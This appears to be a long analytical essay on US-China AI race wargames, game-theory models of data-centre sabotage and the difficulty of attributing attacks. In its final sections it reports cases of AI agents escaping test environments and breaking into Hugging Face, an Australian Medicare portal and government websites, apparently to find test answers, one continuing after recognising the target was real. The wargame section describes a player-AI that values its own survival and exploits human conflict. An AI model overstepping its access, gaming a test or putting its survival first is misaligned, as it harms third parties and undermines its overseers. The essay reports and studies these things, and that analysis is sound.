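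Taiwan came up often in the games. Teams that used hard power before the end of a game mostly did so over the island or in a naval blockade of China. In around a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly for compute, and its military went in to seize TSMC's factories. This set American companies back considerably and sometimes helped China, if it could get the factories running again. But the facilitators judged that Taiwan generally didn't decide the game, because losing the chips slowed AI without stopping it.

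In a game in Paris that TIME's reporter watched, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, not the Chinese team, connected this to Taiwan, announcing that it had raised the odds of an invasion. In the game's 2027, one team deployed an AI that it wasn't sure was safe, and the game ended when the AI escaped and killed everyone.

### How often is "often"?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count the attacks. They write in their summary that races "often" lead to military action by the loser, while their more detailed table has the runner-up attacking in "quite a few games". The example beside that entry is a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent to halt Alphabet's research, or to be in a position to steal it if the operation succeeds. This isn't military action in the usual sense, so some of the losing sides may have used cyberattacks rather than conventional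 force. Because the example combines sabotage with theft, it's also hard to tell how often players wanted to slow the leader down and how often they wanted a copy of its work.

The findings rest largely on memory. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. The form asked them to describe what happened and rank the presence of 11 themes, including military action and espionage. The paper doesn't include those rankings, which could have been the start of a proper count.

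Alexander Saeri, the one author who hadn't run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games. They wrote separate lists of lessons, then grouped the lessons together in a session he led. This is a sensible way to pool recollections, but a game that ends in nuclear war is easier to remember than one that ends uneventfully. The three also acknowledge that they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

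Several rules probably affected how much the teams attacked, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- Soft, hard and cyber power all count towards winning, so teams have a reason to build up the means of attack whether or not they fear a rival. The designers describe the game as implicitly zero-sum.
- Teams can often build cyber power in secret, but everyone sees an army grow. The facilitators found that players also thought of cyberattacks as breaking fewer norms.
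- A hacking operation uses up half of a government's policy actions for two years. Real intelligence services can run many operations at once, so this rule makes attacks more costly than they would be.
- The game has a last turn. A team that attacks then doesn't have to live with the retaliation.

The last of these may be less artificial than it looks. If superintelligence let the winner dominate everyone else, leaders might see its arrival as the last turn. But players know for certain that the game is about to end, which no government would know.

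The players' beliefs matter as much as the rules. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Apart from eight remote games, every session was in Europe, the United States or Singapore. The facilitators noticed that many players were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Much of China's behavior in these games is therefore based on how Westerners who worry about AI guessed a frightened Chinese government would act.

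From 2023, some games used a new "policy tree" based on research into how to govern advanced AI, but the review excludes them. It would be useful to know whether teams attacked less when the rules offered them more peaceful options.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's game starts at a stage that Intelligence Rising reaches only near its end. It is April 2027 in the AI 2027 story, and an American company has just built a superhuman coder. China has already stolen the weights and is running its own copy. According to the project's *About Us* page, the game takes about four hours and suits eight to 14 people. Past players include researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

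In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people, whose roles included a president, a chief of staff and a representative of the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable every round. A dice roll at the start determined the AI's values. The roll went badly for the humans. The AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over humanity's good if it had to pick one.

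Unlike in Intelligence Rising, where teams build the AI, the AI in this game is a player that makes its own plans. An AI that wants to survive has a stake in which data centres get bombed, and it may be advising the human players who are deciding on an attack.

All of the first 30 or so versions of the exercise included cyberattacks. Some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalated to a third world war. In others, governments paid too little attention and the leading company ended up with the power. By July 2026 the team had run about 100 games, Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He recalled that in many of them, though not most, the United States and China agreed to something as drastic as unplugging their data centres, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had already gone rogue.

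Every game included cyberattacks, but this would be more striking if the players had started from peace. The American players start with a grievance because China has just robbed their leading company, and everyone expects superintelligence within months. Many players will also have read AI 2027, in which the President answers the theft with cyberattacks. The project chose this starting point because it considered April 2027 the last moment in its story that was anywhere close to a robust prediction. The exercise can be used to explore what people do after a theft, but it is not evidence that the theft will happen.

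The exercise and the scenario can't confirm each other, because more than a dozen early sessions informed the writing of AI 2027. The rules also don't seem to be public, and a commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked the team to release them. Another person who had played the game felt that its response to creative strategies depended too much on quick rulings, because the facilitator had no time to make better ones.

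### A cautious America and a cautious China

In 2026 one player took part in two variants of the exercise and wrote about both. In the first, the American president was far more competent and far more worried about an AI takeover than the organisers expect a real president to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

China went along because if the talks had failed, the Americans would probably have won the race, at some risk of a takeover. Almost any deal that gave China a share of the future was therefore attractive. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners like Brazil were afraid to back it against the United States. The player doesn't describe any sabotage in this game, and the Americans wouldn't have needed it because they were already likely to win.

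The first variant resembles *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team recommends this course but gives something like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

That plan makes sabotage an agreed penalty. Each country would build its new data centres so that the other could disable or destroy them. The chips might need a regular code from the rival to keep working, or the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose the new data centres, and neither could restart the race with years of extra compute. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wanted the data centres abroad because Chinese missiles landing on ones just outside Washington could easily start a world war. Unlike MAIM, which relies on AI projects that happen to be vulnerable, the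 plan would make them so deliberately, in places where an attack would kill fewer people.

The second variant, "Optimal China", reversed the roles. The Chinese government was now the worried and competent one, and it refused to accept either human extinction or American dominance. The organisers had the companies, Europe and the other human players behave roughly as they expect them to in reality, and this time the AIs won easily.

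China had the right goals but little leverage. It had less compute and fewer allies than the United States. Even if it had led the world in safety research and put all its other resources into catching up, it would have had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't worry about a takeover.

At one point in this game, non-nuclear missiles hit data centres and destroyed much of the world's compute. The player doesn't say who fired them. The attack made Taiwan more important because new chips now made up a larger share of the total. For example, if the world had 100 units of compute and Taiwan added five a month, a month's production would equal 5 percent of the stock. If missiles destroyed 80 units, the same production would equal 25 percent of what was left, and whoever controlled the factories could rebuild fastest. An attack on data centres may therefore give both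 sides a new reason to fight over the island.

The strikes didn't save the humans. According to the player, AIs exploit any conflict between people to advance their own goals, and past a certain point every important person in the game needs an AI adviser. A government that attacks a rival's data centres in that situation might mainly be helping the AIs. But the player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in these exercises.

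Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. One suggestion after the game was that China should push harder for a deal early on, so playing more aggressively didn't have to mean more missiles. China had little time for either, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

Two games are very little evidence that caution works when the leader is cautious and fails when the follower is, though the bargaining logic behind that idea is sound. In the second game, a random draw set the AI's goals. The draw could have produced an aligned AI, and the humans might then have survived even without a deal.

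### Why the two games disagree about deals

The two games have the same rivals and much the same ending in view, but they differ in most of what happens before it.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | About ten years, in two-year turns | The last months before superintelligence, in rounds of a few months |
| Theft of weights | A move that teams may try | China has done it before play starts |
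| The AI | A technology that teams build | A player with goals of its own |
| What dice decide about the AI | Whether it is safe when a team deploys it | What it values at the start |
| Reported attacks | Widespread hacking, with attacks by the losing bloc in "quite a few" games | Cyberattacks in every early version, world war in a few |

The two games' results are more consistent than they look in the table. In Intelligence Rising, players steal and hack for years and mostly hold back military force until someone is about to win. The AI Futures Project's exercise covers almost only that final period, so it makes sense that cyberattacks are constant there and that some games end in world war. In both games, players turn to hacking much more readily than to open war.

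Agreements fail for different reasons in Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise. In Intelligence Rising, few games produce a deal to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when one does, someone usually cheats. The rules may encourage this, because after a treaty the facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it wants to comply or defect. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, deals usually fail because they come after an AI is already out of control. The game is short and starts late, which leaves hardly any time for an earlier deal unless the organisers make the American president unusually cautious from the beginning.

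Both games also assume that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful before play ends. Intelligence Rising reflects its designers' view that such AI is near and probably dangerous, and TIME points out that if they are wrong, their games will have little to do with reality. Researchers could test how the assumption of overwhelming power affects play by running either game under rules that give the winner only a modest and temporary advantage, without telling the players beforehand. If the losing side still attacked, it would be because it feared being dominated, regardless of the AI's actual capabilities.

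## What players in RAND exercises chose to do

In the race games, a team that wants to attack a rival announces it. A real president would first hear from advisers who disagreed with one another, had incomplete intelligence and might not think AI was worth a crisis with China. RAND has built a series of exercises around this advisory stage, and some of the players have held the government jobs they act out.

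### Two hours as the President's advisers

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises each last two hours and have 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. They usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting.

An expert first briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. The players ask questions, discuss what the crisis means for American security and go through courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up. They then advise the President on how to respond. In the second turn, the expert describes a new development, usually a bad one, and the group advises the President again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first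 response. Players do little acting. Someone who represents the Treasury, for example, should defend the department's interests but needn't imitate any real secretary.

The method, called "The Day After," is much older than the current AI race. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* reports that researchers used it to study the spread of nuclear weapons before adapting it to attacks on information systems.

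By October 2025, when RAND published its first results on AGI, it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. Sessions averaged about 13 people and added up to more than 1,400 player-hours. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

Girven, who described the programme for RAND, gives the goal of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for officials to settle everything in advance. Notetakers therefore record which questions the players got stuck on, which abilities they wished the government had and which plans they wished had already been written. RAND's published findings detail why players disagreed but don't include a count of who voted for what.

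The mix of players also varies a lot. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists the participants in four runs of Robot Insurgency, which is about a huge cyberattack. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One session had no principals and nine junior analysts among its 12 players. In another, every player had government experience. A recommendation to attack from the second group would be much better evidence of what Washington would do than the same recommendation from the first.

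### Two Moonshots

The scenario closest to the AI race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

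Both turns start from claims that the players can't check. China might fail to reach AGI in a year however much it spends, and a company asking for public money has a reason to exaggerate. The players realised that they would have to judge these technical claims before anything else.

Much of the players' advice was about helping American companies go faster. They discussed what was holding the companies back and often called for capital investment and looser energy regulations. Some suggested giving AI labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures give a president a way to respond forcefully without interfering with Chinese computers or attacking anyone.

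The players disagreed most about what would happen if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Predd and colleagues found that players' views on this affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action.

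Players' beliefs about safety also affected their choices, so two advisers could read the same intelligence report and favour opposite policies. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who emphasised the risks from AI itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

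Players also disagreed about how much time they had to respond, partly because they defined AGI differently. If AGI means a program that can do most office work, the government might have months or years to respond after it arrives. If it means a program that can rapidly improve itself, the President may have to decide within days. An adviser who uses the second definition has a reason to skip the government's usual procedures, which would also exclude many of the people who might object.

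"More aggressive" could mean anything from tighter export controls to sabotage, and the published findings don't establish how many players would have chosen to attack. They do make an automatic response by the American government seem unlikely. Players in Two Moonshots who learned that a rival might win within a year first wanted to know whether winning would matter, whereas the second-place bloc in Intelligence Rising often turned aggressive near the end.

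Timing probably explains part of the difference. Two Moonshots begins with a Chinese plan, whereas the attacks in Intelligence Rising came when a rival was about to deploy its AI. A government with a year left can still spend money, relax regulations and send spies. In the last month, it would have fewer alternatives to an attack.

#### Cyber Surprise

Cyber Surprise, a scenario that RAND reportedly ran six times, seems to deal more directly with interference. According to secondhand summaries, some of them partly machine-written, the players favoured acquiring or disrupting a Chinese model. That would fit with players' willingness to hack in the race games, but the evidence is too weak to estimate how likely a president would be to approve such an operation.

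An adviser might support acquiring the model but hesitate over disrupting it, because disruption could reveal that the Americans had been inside the network.

### Advice without consequences, and without China

The Day After format makes it easier in some ways to give aggressive advice. Nobody plays the President, so the players can recommend an attack without having to order it. RAND also writes both turns in advance, so a group that recommends sabotage in the first turn of Two Moonshots still gets the American company's announcement in the second and doesn't face a Chinese counterattack. The players also know that the crisis ends in two hours.

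The staff papers could have the opposite effect. Players can suggest their own ideas, but they start from the options the organisers give them. A group short of time will probably discuss a cyberattack if a paper describes it in some detail. If the paper leaves it out, someone has to raise, explain and defend the idea in front of colleagues. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs of Robot Insurgency to sharpen the discussion. Those changes are sensible in an exercise meant to find gaps in planning, but they would make a count of the players' choices harder to interpret.

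The biggest omission is China. A National Security Council exercise can produce evidence only about the American side. In the second turn of Two Moonshots, an American company claims to have AGI, and China then has the strongest reason of any country to attack. Most of the forecasts are about whether the trailing power would attack the leader, but no player in the exercise has to make that decision.

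Other exercises only partly fill the gap. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used the Day After method, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The attackers in that scenario are criminals who misuse a government-backed AI model, so the officials didn't have to decide whether to sabotage another country's project.

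*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, does include a Chinese side, but an AI agent plays it. The agent first disrupted the contractors that carry supplies for the American military. Later it attacked poorly defended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, and it corrupted the data that people were using to make decisions. That attack targeted AI in use rather than a project to build a more powerful model. The agent's choices are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would act, as in any wargame where a language model stands in for a government.

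RAND's Breakwater, reportedly a two-player game about preventive attack, would come closer to showing how a rival might respond, because a second player can react in ways that a prepared briefing doesn't allow. But unless that player knows how Chinese leaders think, the player's choices won't show much about what China would do.

### Why sabotage wins in Root's model

A formal model has to represent both sides, as Root's does. It begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage.

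A simplified payoff table shows which conditions produce that result. Its symbols and values are illustrative and aren't Root's. G is what a country gains from its own AI when nobody interferes, d is the damage it suffers if its rival sabotages it, and a is the advantage it gets from holding its rival back. Carrying out sabotage reduces a country's payoff by c, which includes any diplomatic trouble. The table gives the payoffs to the United States, and China's are symmetric.

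| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | G | G − d |
| **United States sabotages** | G + a − c | G − d + a − c |

In either column, the United States does better by a − c if it sabotages. So if the advantage is worth more than the cost, sabotage is the better choice whatever China does, which is what economists mean by a dominant strategy. China reasons in the same way, and both countries land in the bottom right corner. They regret it if that corner is worse than the top left one, which is true when d is greater than a − c. The full condition for the dilemma is therefore

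0 < a − c < d.

If G is 100, d is 40, a is 30 and c is 10, each country gets 100 when both hold back. A country that sabotages alone gets 120 and its victim gets 60. If both sabotage, each gets 80. Both governments would prefer 100 to 80, but neither can reach 100 by changing only its own choice.

A government that cared only about its own growth would gain nothing by wrecking a foreign data centre, so even a small downside would deter it. Sabotage becomes attractive only when a government also values being ahead or fears what its rival will do with a lead. The quantity *a* measures how much weight a government gives these concerns, and the players in Two Moonshots were in effect disagreeing about its size. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage put it high, while those who didn't had much less reason to support an attack. Root's result is correct for a government that cares only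 about its own growth, but it doesn't show whether that kind of government would be in office.

Better defences could also change the result. If both countries protected their projects well enough to cut the effect of sabotage to a quarter, a would fall from 30 to 7.5, below the cost of 10, and neither would have a reason to attack. Halving the effect wouldn't be enough, because a would still be 15. Mazarr and other supporters of resilience are relying on defences to remove the incentive in this way.

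### What makes it worse, and what could help

#### Wonder weapons

Root then adds "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough might make possible. In the simplified version, suppose such a weapon would be worth 1,000 to its owner and -1,000 to the other country, and that sabotage reduces the victim's chance of getting it by ten percentage points. If the two countries start with equal chances, the advantage from sabotage rises from 30 to 130, and the damage from suffering it rises from 40 to 140.

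Mutual restraint is still worth 100 and mutual sabotage 80, so the two governments lose no more than before by sabotaging each other. But the reward for being the only attacker has risen from 20 to 120. A promise to hold back that was only just believable before the weapon came into view might not be believable afterwards.

#### Playing more than once

Repetition usually makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Suppose each country promises to hold back for as long as the other does, and to sabotage in every later round if the other cheats. A cheat gains a − c once, then loses the benefits of mutual restraint from then on. If w is how much each round counts compared with the one before, holding back is the better choice when

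w ≥ (a − c) / d.

With the original values, cooperation requires the next round to count at least half as much as this one, so its relative weight, w, must be at least 0.5. With the wonder weapon, w must be at least about 0.86. If there is a 30 percent chance that someone wins the race before the next round, w can't be more than 0.7, which is enough for cooperation with the original values but not with the wonder weapon.

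Root finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. One reason could be that the wonder weapon may soon end the contest, which leaves a government with little to fear from future punishment. A lead that carries over between rounds could also worsen the competition by making early gains more valuable. Punishment also depends on the victim knowing that someone has cheated, which it may not if the sabotage is covert.

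#### Striking first

The option of a pre-emptive strike adds a further danger. Suppose a country would lose 20 points by striking first, because a war would follow. It would lose 100 points if it were struck first, and nothing if peace continued. Both countries would prefer peace. But if one of them thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the other is about to strike, its expected loss from waiting is more than 20 points, and striking first looks better.

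The other country can reason the same way and may then attack because it expects to be attacked, even though both governments started out wanting peace. This is more worrying than an attack driven by simple ambition, because it requires only mistrust.

#### Shared danger

Shared danger is the only addition Root thinks could help, because it might lead the two countries to cooperate in stopping the spread of dangerous AI.

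In the simplified version, suppose sabotage makes an AI disaster more likely, perhaps because the victim cuts back on safety testing to make up for lost time. If the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 for each country and sabotage makes it three percentage points more likely, the attacker's expected loss rises by 30, which outweighs the original gain of 20 from sabotage. In the version with the wonder weapon, the probability of disaster would have to rise by more than 12 percentage points to outweigh the gain of 120.

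In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, fear of disaster couldn't deter either state because waiting was no safer than racing. Here, by contrast, the attacker's decision changes the odds of disaster.

The shared danger from AI could also encourage sabotage. If a government thinks its rival is about to release an AI that the rival can't control, sabotage might seem to make a disaster less likely. Some teams in Intelligence Rising attacked for this reason. Whether fear of AI leads to cooperation therefore depends on whether leaders think an attack would make the other side's project more or less dangerous.

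A separate game-theory report from RAND models a milder choice, in which each country decides whether to accelerate towards AGI. The result depends on how the countries weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, which include great-power conflict and uncontrolled AI. RAND explains in its newsletter that each country might race for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge, but that both might cooperate if they judged the risks greater than the benefits.

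The American and Chinese governments can communicate, unlike the newsletter's two prisoners. Talking wouldn't be enough to escape the dilemma in the table, because a country that believed the other's promise would still do better by breaking its own. Talking could help if the governments exchanged information that changed their estimates of, for example, how dangerous the technology was or how little a lead would be worth.

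### Did a think tank propose bombing Chinese data centres?

In early September 2026, several headlines presented Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which the American think tank CNAS had published on 27 August, as a proposal to attack Chinese AI data centres. An incident monitor run by the OECD listed it under the title *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) used a headline that translates as "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres".

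Both sources are worded more carefully below the headline. The OECD entry, which an AI system wrote, describes the CNAS report as "suggesting" strikes. Guancha's first sentence describes a public discussion of strikes and other "extreme measures".

None of the nine recommendations in the CNAS report's executive summary mentions a strike. The closest is for an exercise to explore when and how Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Others include diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI.

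Stokes discusses force as an option. Wilkins quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". According to press accounts, he wanted the government to consider strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before it was finished. Agencies would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. Stokes also warned that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries.

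Stokes wants the government to consider strikes, as the headline on Wilkins's article correctly reports, but he doesn't propose carrying them out. Wilkins blurs this distinction in his opening line, where the idea is to "simply bomb" the competition.

Stokes seems more comfortable with covert methods. He writes that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that the cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins treats the United States as the laggard, but the CNAS report considers what happens when either country is ahead, so the same reasoning could apply to a Chinese attack on an American company.

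The report doesn't predict that any of this will happen, either. Wilkins writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, but CNAS makes no forecast and asks what would follow if AGI were imminent or already here. Stokes doubts that AGI is the guiding goal in China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, and thinks it might never be. He adds that AGI might not arrive suddenly or visibly, in which case a president might never get a clear moment to decide.

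Stokes advises the US government to prepare to steal a Chinese AGI. He is less firm about attack, and recommends an exercise to find out whether and when the government would try to stop such a system. Theft would still take work, since Stokes says American intelligence hasn't been organised to collect technological secrets for decades.

Readers in Beijing who see only the headline may miss the difference between considering a strike and proposing one. A government deciding whether to strike first needs to estimate how likely its rival is to do the same, and a headline like Guancha's can only raise that estimate.

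## Whether the victim would know who attacked

If an American AI company's biggest training run went wrong and the President suspected China, the President would want to know before acting whether there was an attack (detection), who carried it out (attribution), and whether the government could prove it to allies, the public or Beijing (proof). Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. For example, a company might discover a break-in within hours but never learn who was responsible, and an intelligence agency might know who did it from an intercepted call that it has to keep secret.

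The forecasts and games treat detection and attribution very differently:

| | Does the victim know it was attacked? | Does it know who did it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, theft of Agent-2 | Yes, a monitoring system notices the transfer | Yes, officials see at once that a state was responsible |
| AI 2027, early sabotage | The attackers hope not | The attackers hope not |
| MAIM | It must at least expect sabotage | Not necessarily, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
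| Intelligence Rising | The facilitator decides | The facilitator decides |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | Yes, before play starts | Yes, China |
| Robot Insurgency | Yes, people have died | Only in the second turn, when a briefing gives the answer |

Wargame organisers have a practical reason to tell players who carried out the sabotage. A game that lasts a few hours has no time for an investigation that might take months. But telling players also removes the uncertainty about the attacker that a real president would probably face.

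### Would Washington notice a theft?

The cyberwar in AI 2027 starts because OpenBrain notices the theft of Agent-2. Dean asked ten security specialists how likely such a theft was to be detected. They estimated that if a state stole frontier weights from the United States in 2027, there was a 46.9 percent chance that the US government would find out in under a month. Dean raised the figure slightly because the government in the story is already paying close attention to AI, and so assumed that it would find out within four weeks.

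The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes an event slightly less likely than not part of the plot. If the specialists were right, there is about an even chance that the President would still not know about the theft a month later, and so would have no reason to retaliate. OpenBrain would also have less reason to tighten its security, so Chinese hackers might be able to steal a better model later.

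The poll question covers only detection. If investigators who knew about a theft had an 80 percent chance of naming the thief within the same month (an invented figure), the chance that the President would have a name by then would be

0.469 × 0.8 ≈ 0.38.

Weights are at least a large file, and someone may notice terabytes leaving a building. Sabotage doesn't require the attacker to take anything out.

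### Why sabotage can look like bad luck

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and many things go wrong even without sabotage. Chips fail, bad data gets into the training set, and small coding mistakes make a model slightly worse without stopping the run. Sometimes a finished model performs worse than expected, and the engineers can't agree why.

A saboteur who changes some of the data or code can produce the same symptoms as an engineering mistake, and the longer the engineers think the mistake is their own, the longer the damage lasts. The early attacks in Dean's forecast are covert for this reason. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that attack code doesn't appear in satellite images and that even changes to a centrifuge's settings may go unnoticed.

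An example with invented numbers shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Suppose a company has 20 serious training faults a year, and one of them is sabotage. Before anyone investigates a particular fault, the odds that it is sabotage are 1 to 19. Engineers then find an unexplained login, which is ten times as likely to turn up after sabotage as after an ordinary fault. The new odds are

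10 × (1/19) = 10/19,

or a probability of about 34 percent. The innocent explanation is still the better bet.

If the company has just caught a foreign agent and its managers think half of their faults are sabotage, the same login raises the probability of sabotage to 91 percent. Two governments could therefore disagree, from the same evidence, about whether they had been attacked. A nervous government would mistake some ordinary faults for attacks, while a relaxed one would miss some real attacks.

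A missile strike leaves much less doubt, because the damage is clearly from an attack and radar may show where the missile came from. Other physical attacks can be harder to recognise or trace. A fire at a data centre's power supply could be arson or the result of poor maintenance, and drones launched from inside the victim's own country, like those in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, have no foreign launch site to trace.

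### Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise best shows what advisers do when they know there has been an attack but not who did it. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world. The intelligence agencies can't say who is responsible, but the players must still recommend a response.

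All four groups discussed who had done it, because their advice depended on the answer:

- If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also keep China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they might need a broad international coalition and would want China in it.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread.

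Smith and colleagues report that players thought the United States could not both mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask for its help in shutting down networks. If the players blamed China and the culprit was an AI, they would be threatening the country whose help they most needed.

Players also looked for measures that a president could take while investigators worked and that would make sense whoever was responsible. They called these "no-regret" options. They included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

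Stopping there might be hard, though. Players in every run worried about further attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. They also feared that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, so they asked for ways to deter that too. Both worries are strongest early on, when the government knows least.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread through computer systems worldwide. The agents are taking over factories and don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

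All four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They all thought international cooperation was vital and wished Washington had already set up a back channel with Beijing for this kind of emergency. In the two runs that discussed what to tell the public, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

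Even after blaming an AI, players wanted to know where the agents had come from, who owned them, and whether the attack was accidental or deliberate. They doubted that the government could find this out alone, since most AI experts work for private companies and the evidence would be on networks that the government doesn't own.

The evidence has limits. Robot Insurgency is about an attack that kills people, but a government whose AI project had only slowed down would be under less pressure to respond within days. Players who had come to an exercise about AGI also had an obvious reason to suspect an AI, whereas officials in a real meeting might conclude sooner that China was responsible. The scenario's one-week investigation is also fast compared with real cases. RAND may run a future version in which players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, which would help show how much that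 ability changes their advice.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026, several organisations had to deal with break-ins by AI agents that no government or criminal had sent.

The best-documented case is from July 2026, when an intruder got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours and worked out what the intruder had done, but it still didn't know which model powered the agents. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

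Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Five days after the breach was disclosed, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face because it seemed likely to have the answers to the test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

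OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had detected the attack before OpenAI did, but only OpenAI's admission established who was to blame. Even then, The Record noted that the two companies' accounts of how the agents got in differed materially. Two hostile governments would find it much harder to agree on what happened than these companies, which were cooperating.

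#### The Medicare portal

An Australian case took far longer to come out. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

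The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. They did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email was sent. The public found out later in September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the Prime Minister said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information.

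The published timeline gives no sign that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before the email. Two of three organisations that Anthropic's Claude models broke into during security tests also knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic missed a fourth case, from January, when it first searched about 141,000 test transcripts, and found it only in August, according to SecurityWeek.

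In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It judged that the practical effects were minimal.

#### If the server had been Chinese

None of these agents disabled an AI project, and the companies eventually admitted what their agents had done. But suppose an American company's agent had broken into a Chinese AI lab instead of an Australian health portal, and the lab had noticed.

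Chinese investigators might correctly trace the agent to the American company but wrongly conclude that the US government had ordered the attack. If Beijing complained, the White House might ask the company, which might check its records and find nothing. Washington would then deny, sincerely but falsely, that any American was involved. The company might not find the evidence for two months, and by then the Chinese government would have little reason to believe the new explanation.

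The agent in the Medicare case created a small test file on the server and read it back. This did no harm, but an investigator who didn't know the agent's task could reasonably take it as preparation for an attack. Lohn says it can be hard to tell whether an intruder plans to spy or to destroy, and that the intruder may not have decided yet.

The agents' reasoning was just as hard for the victims to guess because, unlike Anthropic, they couldn't read the transcripts. In Anthropic's three cases, one model recognised that its target was real and kept attacking, another convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and a third stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

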